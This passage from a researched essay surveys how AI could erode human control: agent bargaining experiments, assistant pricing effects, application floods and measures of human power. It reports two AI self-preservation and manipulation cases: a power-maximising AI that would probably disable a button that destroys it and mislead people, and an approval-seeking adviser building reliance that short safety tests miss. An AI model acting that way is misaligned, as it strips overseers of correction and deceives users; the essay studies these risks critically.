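The cookie chain and Walmart are better evidence than market share because they show who made the decisions. A chain's market share doesn't show whether its managers can choose their own stock. Nearly all of these changes happened before companies had today's AI. They make it plausible that easier access to information moves decisions to the centre, but researchers would have to follow firms as they adopt AI to find out whether it has the same effect.

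Several forces could keep decisions local. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a salesman reads in a customer's face, and AI has fewer examples of rare cases to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect both of these human advantages to shrink. Distance can also keep decisions local, though not necessarily in human hands. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because it can't wait for instructions from Earth. Law and custom protect the human role more directly. Licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor, privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and many people would want a human judge even if software were as good.

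Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large firms may turn economic power into political power by lobbying and by influencing what people read. They think the danger depends on whether anyone can hold the firms to account. Centralising a decision can even increase collective control. If a city council takes over timetabling from its bus depot managers, the managers lose authority, but passengers who can vote may gain some. Customers of a private chain have no such vote when it takes over decisions from its shop managers.

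### When one side has the better agent

People can also keep the right to decide and still do badly because someone else has a better AI agent. Sharp and colleagues distinguish inequalities in whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These inequalities can compound, since a firm may have both better agents and more of them. They think agents could divide people in ways that earlier technology didn't, because agents compete directly with each other. For example, a landlord with a better negotiating agent than his tenant's might get a higher rent.

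Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each to spend then haggled on the employees' behalf in the company's chat system, without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

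Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out their deals. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

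The people with the weaker model don't seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

This is suggestive, but a group of 28 is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. The true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The participants were all volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues over small sums. But in an ordinary market, people would find the difference even harder to notice, because they wouldn't see what a better agent would have got them.

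Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When two OpenAI models of different strength met, the stronger one did better. GPT-5-mini got 42% of the gains when it bought from a copy of itself, while the stronger GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini.

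A company's best model didn't always bargain well against those of other companies. When selling to the other two companies' best models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker can matter more than its general ability. But they paired only the best models across companies, so they haven't shown that a weak model from one company can beat a strong one from another.

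Instructions also affected who gained. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round of bargaining. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67% of the gains when it was the more patient side, meaning that it lost less from delay, and 26% when the seller was. Across the main experiment, the researchers could explain only about 15% of the variation in how the gains were split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. Perhaps agents respond more to a number that both sides know than to an instruction about bargaining style.

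Weak models risk more than a poor price. Among the least capable models from the three companies, 19% of negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering accounted for nearly all of these deals. The agents had instructions to refuse such deals, and a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced this by calculating the profit. So a weak agent's worst mistakes may be easier to prevent than its ordinary disadvantage in bargaining.

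### Who keeps the savings

A good agent can save its user money, but sellers may respond by changing their prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated this in a car rental market where language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental firms. The firms charged a daily rate, a refuelling fee and a fee for extras that they added to every booking. A renter could avoid the refuelling fee only by filling the tank herself, but either she or an assistant could cancel the extras online before a deadline. Half the renters got assistants partway through the simulation.

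Economic theory suggests that AI assistants could raise prices for people who don't have them. Fees let a firm advertise a lower daily rate, so customers who pay them subsidise customers who avoid them. If assistants help half the customers avoid a fee, firms may raise the daily rate for everyone. Huang and Xiao measured how the models behaved and used those figures in a simpler simulation, which forecast that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day.

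Assistants that could cancel the extras saved their users $13.70 a day before the firms reacted and $8.70 a day afterward. The firms raised the daily rate by $4.40 but cut their fees. The fee cuts also helped people without assistants, who paid only about $0.40 a day more overall, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $0.60 less to $1.30 more.

The reassuring finding that people without assistants paid almost nothing extra on average is fragile. They paid about $1.70 a day more in the first ten simulated markets, and the average came close to zero only after twenty more markets were added. The result also depended on how the firms behaved. When language models ran the firms but simple programs played the renters, the firms defended their fees, and people without assistants paid $5.60 more. When models from a different company played every role, people without assistants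 paid $4.70 less.

The simulated renters also behaved unlike real ones. They read the terms on 82% of days, whereas at most about one human shopper in a hundred opens them, but they often failed to act on what they had read. Of the $8.70 that assistants saved, $3.70 came from making sure that renters had a car, because some renters without assistants never finished booking and had to take taxis. Most human travellers would presumably remember to book, so assistants could save them less, unless they gain more from having the terms read for them.

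### A personal AI for everyone

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that people would still lose influence even if everyone had a capable, loyal AI agent. Firms and states would have agents too, since it would be strange if AI companies supplied loyal agents to every citizen but kept none for themselves. Firms and states could also spend more on computing power than individuals, so their agents would be better.

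Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit thinks AI would widen this gap, because companies that let AI do their thinking would escape two limits of relying on human brains. An outsider can sometimes outwit even a rich company's cleverest employee, and companies lose information as it passes between employees. An individual would gain less from AI, because a human brain is already good at running one person's life.

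Firms would have an advantage even if their agents were no more capable than anyone else's. A thousand agents working for one insurer share a goal and can pool all their information, while the agents of a thousand policyholders serve people with different aims and may struggle to coordinate a response. Kulveit thinks personal agents are worth having, because it would be worse if only firms and states had agents, but he concludes that people also need a state that works to empower its citizens.

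The bargaining experiments support part of this argument. The stronger of two similar models usually took more of the gains, but not all of them. Against GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini still got 35% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Kulveit probably has much larger differences in mind, and he says nobody has a good theory of how they would affect a negotiation.

The disadvantage also depends on the task. A tenant whose landlord has clearly broken the law by keeping her deposit only needs an agent that knows the law and can fill in the form, and a far cleverer agent on the landlord's side can't change much. If the law is unclear and they go to court, his better agent could win him the case.

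One reader of Kulveit's essay thought that personal agents could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage. This is most plausible when people want the same thing, as policyholders might after an insurer raises everyone's premium. The same reader suggested that people could live well without power if AI systems cared about them the way owners care about their pets. That may be true, but it would mean giving up human agency, because people couldn't dismiss the AI systems that looked after them.

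Another reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful agent, adapted to that citizen's values. The agents would debate on the citizens' behalf in a parliament with fixed rules. The reader thought the government would also have to ban private agents, because otherwise the rich would buy better ones and reckless people would gain an advantage by supervising theirs less.

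Sharp and colleagues discuss a milder idea, "universal basic agency". Like Krier's basic agent, it would entitle every citizen to a minimum level of help from AI. The state could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, and the law could require an agent to act only in its user's interest. But firms could still have more and better agents than individual citizens.

If the government provided everyone with an equal agent, that would address the problem, but it would also give the government great power over its citizens. Someone suing the tax office wouldn't want another branch of the same government able to rewrite her agent's instructions. Sharp and colleagues also warn that if a government backs a single provider, people may be unable to leave it. Subsidizing several independent agents would reduce both risks, though some people would then have better agents than others.

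### Models that anyone can download

People depend less on any one company or government if they can download an AI model, because its maker can't take their copy away. The best downloadable models are now fairly close to the best closed ones, which people can use only through their owners. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the gap at about three months on December 3. The research group Epoch AI calculated that it has averaged four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private tests, which developers can't train their models to pass.

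A few months hardly matter for many purposes. If last summer's model could check a lease, this winter's downloadable model can probably do it too. But a few months may matter a great deal in a contest with a company that has the newest model, because AI is improving quickly. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

The gap between downloadable and closed models may not close. The newsletter Interconnects describes downloadable models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable work. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that closed models may pull further ahead by learning directly from their users' feedback, while companies increasingly use downloadable models for repetitive tasks. If so, downloadable models would spread the ability to do routine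 work, while the companies with the best models would keep their lead in everything else.

Few people can run the largest downloadable models themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Sharp and colleagues point out that publishing a model doesn't remove the barriers to using it, because people still need the computers and expertise.

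Most people will therefore rent such a model from a company that runs it. They still gain some independence, because several companies can run the same model and customers can switch between them. A small firm or a city government might be able to run its own copy. Downloadable models spread power quite widely among organisations but do less for individuals.

### Agents at the gates of platforms

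Agents might also weaken the hold that large websites have over their users, who often stay because leaving takes too much effort. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, suggest that an agent could compare prices across many sites, manage subscriptions and challenge unfair charges, services that mainly rich people can afford now. Agents could also find other customers with the same complaint and help them leave together, which would give users some of the coordination that Kulveit thinks they lack.

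Platforms may try to block such agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose software can shop on Amazon for its users, and obtained a court order that kept the software off its site while the case continued. A federal appeals court lifted the order on August 4, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under laws against computer intrusion. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also said barring the agent "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

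This was a limited victory for people who want to use agents. The case isn't over, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted limits to their decision. The ruling concerned laws against computer intrusion, so platforms may still be able to forbid agents in their terms of service. They can also make their sites hard for agents to use. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, people with assistants that could act for them cancelled the extras in time in 97% of rentals. When a firm accepted cancellations only by phone, this fell to at most 13%.

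Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would have to identify themselves. Platforms would have to say which agents they block and why, and could restrict agents only as far as necessary to prevent a concrete harm. Under this rule, a platform could not block agents to stop customers from leaving, but it might be able to limit their traffic, since platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

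Even if platforms had to admit agents, the companies that supply the agents could take over the platforms' power. A person might find it harder to leave an agent with a ten-year record of her purchases and messages than to leave a shop, and its supplier could charge businesses for recommending them to her. Pattison and colleagues point to the ACCESS Act, a bill in the US Congress meant to help people move their data between platforms. A similar right to move data between agents would make it easier for people to leave an agent that favored its supplier's interests over theirs.

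## Why individual gains can cancel out when everyone has them

An agent that cancels a customer's unwanted subscriptions is just as useful to her when every other customer has one, but an agent that buys her concert tickets a second before anyone else can is useful only until other fans have one too. To work out what AI does for a whole group, we have to ask whether each person's gain would survive if everyone else had it.

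A positional gain is an advantage that lasts only while others lack it. In the economist Fred Hirsch's standard example from 1976, everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Congestion, which can make everyone worse off than before, happens when people share something limited, such as a road or an employer's attention, and each person's use leaves less for the rest.

### Ten jobs and 5,000 applications

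Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 50 employers advertise jobs. Only ten employers will hire, one person each, and applicants can't tell which ten. Each applicant has time to write five applications, and employers choose at random among the people who apply. Then AI lets everyone apply to all 50.

| | Applications per employer | One applicant's chance of a job | Everyone else's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
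| **Nobody has AI** | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| **Only she has AI** | 11 | about 67% | about 9% |
| **Everyone has AI** | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| **Everyone but her has AI** | 99 | about 1% | 10% |

Suppose 100 people are competing for ten jobs, and each writes five applications. An AI that lets one of them send 50 gives that person a large advantage. Once everyone has it, employers receive 5,000 applications instead of 500, and still only ten people get jobs. Anyone who went back to sending five would be at a disadvantage, so the applicants are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an application takes two minutes to read, employers now need 167 hours instead of 17.

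The extra reading might be worth it if employers could pick out the best of 100 applicants as reliably as the best of ten, because the jobs would then go to better-suited people. That depends on whether an application still shows anything about the person who sent it.

### When a good cover letter stops meaning much

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small jobs. They used records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model score the cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post, with most of the weight on how well the letter fitted the job.

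Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than another helped a worker as much as cutting her price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote letters that fitted the job better and were more likely to do the job well. By 2024, a letter that stood out as much helped only as much as a price cut of about $15. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones had taken less time.

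Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs that led to a hire barely changed, so each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its old level. Employers' clicks suggest that they seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so most of the extra applications probably went unread.

This looks very much like the example with ten jobs, but AI may not have caused all of it. The average worker sent only 23% more applications, while the number of workers applying grew by 46% and employers posted fewer jobs. AI may have attracted some of the newcomers by writing their letters, but the website could also have grown for other reasons.

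To isolate the effect of losing the information in letters, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it with uninformative letters. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for less able workers. The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, since real letters kept some of their value.

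*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website in 2023, when it gave the letter-writing tool to members on its more expensive plans. Access to the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though this estimate is uncertain. Across the market, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether it got a reply fell by half, and employers paid more attention to workers' past reviews. The study found no change in total hiring. If the 5% gain was real, the extra replies presumably would otherwise have gone to members without the tool. Newcomers may have lost the most, since they have no reviews.

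In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast from Empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI could make skill easier to see under some conditions, for instance if skilled people got much more out of it than others did. On Freelancer.com, AI seems to have made skill harder to see, because the weakest writers improved most.

AI can increase the number of job posts that don't lead to a hire, as well as the number of applications. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton report an experiment in which an online job market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. The offer made employers 19% more likely to post a job, but no more people found work, because the extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

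### Forty thousand papers a month

Scientists also compete for readers. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before a journal has reviewed them, relies on volunteers to screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken eight years. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors who send many poor papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

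On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap while it improves its screening. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have reduced submissions, since nobody knows how many papers people would have sent without it. But it can't stop growth that comes from many people each sending a little more. If 10,000 researchers go from one paper a month to two, arXiv gets 10,000 more papers a month without anyone exceeding the cap.

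Some of the additional papers contain real discoveries that AI made possible, but the worthless ones also take up volunteers' time.

### Similar papers and similar stories

People can also lose variety when they all use the same kind of help. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year, received almost five times as many citations and came to lead a research project 1.4 years sooner than those who didn't. Some of these gains are positional, because citations depend on readers' limited attention and the number of projects to lead is also limited.

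Hao and colleagues measured variety by using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. This distance was typically 4.6% shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

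That doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed by 4.6%. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and most used older methods such as image classifiers. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, may well resemble each other more than papers picked at random. If AI helps scientists write more papers, those papers could cover more ground in total even if each batch covers less. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

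AI can push research into less-studied areas by supplying missing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did this for proteins whose structure nobody had worked out. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) report that basic research on these proteins rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on proteins with known structures. They have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

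The best-known evidence on creative work is an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024. They asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4. When writers could see up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than stories written without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more like each other. The gain in novelty may therefore depend partly on other writers not using AI, since each reader saw only a few stories and a twist becomes less surprising with repetition.

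Later work suggests that people can avoid this loss, but not just by switching models. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The same year, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the story experiment with ideas from ten AI characters that had different backgrounds and tastes, and the stories were as varied as those written without AI. A magazine editor could ask for this variety, but a single writer has less reason to, because she wants one good story and doesn't see the many others that resemble it.

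### What institutions do about the flood

A cap is the simplest response. In the job example, a limit of five applications each would restore the original 10% chance and save employers 150 hours. Most applicants would lose nothing, but someone whom most employers overlook, perhaps because of a career gap, may need 50 attempts.

Avasthi (2026) makes a similar objection to arXiv's cap. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, while a business that sells fake papers can submit them under different names. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so authors may not risk submitting unusual work. In her view, authors lose the freedom to decide when their work is ready to share, which was the point of such websites. Her case is strongest for researchers who rarely submit but finish several papers at once. A limit of 24 papers a year would let these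 researchers submit them together and still stop people who submit three every month.

Fees discourage people who aren't serious. Emma Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that employers could pay ten cents or a dollar to have AI write a job post. Freelancer.com already combined a fee with a cap when Cui and colleagues studied it. Free members could apply for six jobs a month, while the $8.95 plan that included the AI tool allowed 100. But a fee also deters serious applicants who are poor. At $1 an application, applying to all 50 employers would cost $50, which is little to someone with a good salary who wants a better one, but quite a lot to someone who has been out of work for a year.

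Identity checks stop one person from posing as a hundred. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, discuss systems that give each human a single verified identity, for example by scanning the iris. These checks alone don't stop a real person from telling her agent to apply for everything, so a website would still need a limit or a fee. They also make it harder to stay anonymous, and whoever runs them can shut people out. In January 2026, arXiv introduced a milder version that requires new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, which is easy for a student at a large university but hard for someone who knows nobody in the field.

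The remaining option is to let AI do the reading. Avasthi would prefer this to a cap, with software checking whether a paper's data support its claims. Employers could also have AI read all 5,000 applications, so nobody would have to ration them. But employers would then leave much of the choice to AI, and applicants would use their own AI to write whatever scores well in the screening. If many employers bought the same model, it would make the same mistakes about an applicant at each of them.

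AI screening may discourage some people from applying. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would match them with employers. A cap on applications is cruder than AI screening, but everyone can see it and argue about the number, whereas an applicant rejected by a model may not know that no person read her letter.

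### Gains that add up

Many gains from AI aren't positional, so they keep their value when other people have them too. A patient whose AI correctly recognises her appendicitis loses nothing when the patient in the next bed is also correctly diagnosed, and if his illness is contagious, his diagnosis can help protect her. A program that keeps a charity's accounts still works when other charities have one. Anyone can use a proved theorem, no matter how many others do.

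We can tell the two kinds of gain apart by imagining that everyone has the tool and asking whether there is now more of what people wanted. Everyone can have a correct diagnosis, but if there are only ten jobs, better application letters can't get an eleventh person hired.

The same piece of work often produces both kinds of gain. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, every mathematician gained the theorem, but no one else could be the first to prove it. A correct diagnosis is useful to a patient however many other people get one, but the patient may then have to queue for an operation, and the queue will lengthen if AI correctly refers thousands more people. Gains that cancel out among competitors can still benefit their customers. If all the programmers on Freelancer.com use AI to write better software, none of them gets ahead of the others, but their clients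 get better software.

Researchers can easily mistake a gain that comes at other people's expense for one that would remain if everyone had it. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) gave some of nearly half a million jobseekers software that improved their writing, and those who got it were 8% more likely to find work. But they were competing with the people who didn't get it. Suppose half the jobseekers had help and the number of jobs was fixed. If 10.4% of those with help and 9.6% of the others found work, those with help would be about 8% more likely to find work, but the total number of people hired would be the same as if no one had help.

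Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing whole markets. In a French study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young, educated jobseekers who got intensive help across 235 local areas. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later, but this came partly at the expense of jobseekers who didn't, and the programme had very little net benefit. Researchers could run a similar trial of AI by giving it to every jobseeker in some towns and to none in others, then counting how many people in each town found work.

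## How to measure human control and how to protect it

A trial that gave AI to every jobseeker in some towns would show whether more people there found work, but not whether they could change anything if the result was bad. To find that out, researchers have to measure control. Some calculate the power of a vote, some use information theory, and some collect statistics on who makes decisions and spends money.

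### The chance that one vote decides

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by the chance that her vote decides the result. Suppose a resident and 100 others vote on whether to build a bus lane, and each of the others votes yes or no by tossing a coin. Her vote decides the result only if the others split 50–50. The others can vote in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and C(100, 50) of these are ties, because that is the number of ways to pick the 50 people who vote yes.

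chance of deciding = C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

Her voting power is therefore about 8%. When the number of other voters, n, is large, her power is close to √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.8% for 10,000 others. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the others vote as if by tossing fair coins. If each of the 100 others has a 60% chance of voting yes, her power falls to 1%.

An individual's voting power is a poor measure of collective control. A citizen of a large democracy has almost no voting power and a dictator's subject has none, but only the citizen belongs to a group that can remove its government.

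It is better at showing what happens when votes move together. Suppose 30 of the other 100 residents let the same AI model vote for them, and it casts all 30 the same way. The remaining voters usually split fairly evenly, so the model, with less than a third of the votes, decides the result more than 99.9% of the time. The woman's chance of deciding the result falls from 8% to about 0.01%.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking the size and membership of minimal decisive coalitions of voters over time. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if they need every member to do so. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of the ten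 consists entirely of people. At the end point of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

Counting the seats people hold on a committee can miss a loss of control. Even if people hold all five seats, they may never hear of the proposal they would have preferred if an AI chooses which three reach them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers this "agenda control" the subtlest way to lose agency.

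### Empowerment on a grid

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that doesn't need a vote. They called it empowerment and defined it as the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry into her future situation.

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(a) is how often she takes action a, p(s|a) is the chance that this action leads to situation s, and p(s) is the overall chance of s. The sum runs over all actions and situations, and the maximum is over all the ways she could mix her actions. The unit is the bit, which equals a free choice between two results.

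Suppose a person stands in a room divided into a three-by-three grid of squares. She can step up, down, left or right, or stay where she is, and if she walks into a wall she stays put. When each action from a given square always has the same result, her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares she can choose from.

| Where she is | Squares she can choose | Empowerment after one move |
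|---|---|---|
| **Centre** | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| **Middle of a side** | 4 | 2 bits |
| **Corner** | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| **Locked in one square** | 1 | 0 bits |

If an assistant ignores her half the time and moves her at random instead, she can still end up in any of the five squares from the centre, but her empowerment drops from 2.32 bits to 0.55. If the assistant always takes her to the nicest square whatever she does, her empowerment is zero, even if she likes it there.

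*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses empowerment to detect harm to bystanders. An assistant that helps one person can leave a bystander unable to reach some situations through her own actions, even though other people could still bring them about. A measure based only on which situations remain possible would miss this harm.

Empowerment doesn't measure whether people know what their actions do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. She would have enormous empowerment under Klyubin and his colleagues' formula.

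### An AI that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of human power based on the goals people can actually attain, and suggested making it the objective of AI systems. They revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI would consider every goal a person might have, without trying to work out which ones she holds, and estimate her chance C of attaining each, given how people really behave. Goals that take longer would count for less.

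a person's power = log₂ of the sum of C² over all her possible goals

Squaring the chance of attaining each goal favours reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, because 1² + 1² = 2. Someone with four possible goals, each attainable only half the time, has zero bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

The formula also penalises an AI that overwhelms people with options. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as to pick any one of the others.

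| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| **19** | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| **100** | 17% | 1.5 bits |

An AI that maximised this measure would offer her 19 options, while one that maximised Klyubin and his colleagues' measure would offer as many as it could.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives most weight to those who have least. In its simplest version, a person with three bits of power and a person with one have a combined score of 0.68. Moving one bit from the stronger person to the weaker raises the score to 1. Giving the stronger person unlimited power instead would raise it no higher than 1.

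Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI with this objective would make binding promises so that people could plan around it, and would ask for confirmation when people are prone to mistakes. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and the AI asks them to confirm each order, only about 1% of the orders it carries out will be wrong.

The AI would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if this helped them cooperate. People who can't get rid of an AI can't replace it, and the ability to replace it is one of the things that separates delegation from permanent disempowerment. A high score on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee human control.

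These predictions come from simplified mathematical cases, and nobody has yet tested the objective on people. The AI would also score actions using its own model of how people behave, and errors in that model could make some actions score too high. Heitzig and Potham therefore propose that the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. They mention that the measure could include goals people attain as a group, but don't develop this. If the measure left out group goals, an AI might give every resident more choice about where to live while the town remained unable to clean its air.

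### Measuring a loss that builds up slowly

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) offers a disempowerment index for people who take advice from an AI. The index is how well a person could have done on her own at the beginning minus how well she can expect to do now, both judged by what she wanted at the beginning. Any help the adviser has given her reduces the loss. Oberman rejects empowerment for this purpose because the difference between two empowerment figures doesn't show how much of what the person wanted has been lost.

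In the model, her reliance is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with every message.

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 54% of the time after ten messages and eventually 67% of the time.

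An adviser that is rewarded for approval may gain by building up reliance first, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so a safety test that used short sessions would miss the problem. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and that erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither measure undoes harm that has already happened.

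The model leaves out people who use advice to think for themselves. A driver who sees an unusual route on her app may guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. The model also treats her preferences as fixed, though a persuasive adviser might change those too.

### Who decides, and who spends

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking society-wide indicators, such as the share of the economy that AI systems control and how much they spend without supervision. But it is hard to decide what to count. Suppose a retailer's AI places 990 orders worth $1,000 each, while its managers make ten decisions worth $500,000 each about opening and closing shops. The managers make 1% of the decisions but direct 83% of the spending.

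Figures on how widely people use AI are even harder to interpret, because a programmer who has AI write all her code may have more or less control over her work as a result. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators across the economy, culture and society. In August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about an initiative to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Any such index has to distinguish AI use that increases people's control from use that reduces it.

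RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess each new model's effect on human decisions. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. But a falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that its supervisors have stopped paying attention. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing supervisors with cases they ought to reject. A reader replied that this would still miss supervisors who notice a problem but keep quiet because they fear being held liable.

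Trends in user feedback to AI companies are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which Claude's users gave feedback, the share that was potentially disempowering grew between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This may be because people came to trust Claude more, or because different people started giving feedback.

Researchers can also test the AI models directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models on six behaviours. For each behaviour, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another graded the 25 models' answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost points for each fault, such as giving a student the solution when she had asked for hints.

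| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Respecting a user's unusual values** | 42.1% |
| **Correcting misinformation** | 39.6% |
| **Leaving important decisions to the user** | 39.2% |
| **Encouraging learning** | 33.5% |
| **Keeping social boundaries** | 33.0% |
| **Asking clarifying questions** | 24.2% |

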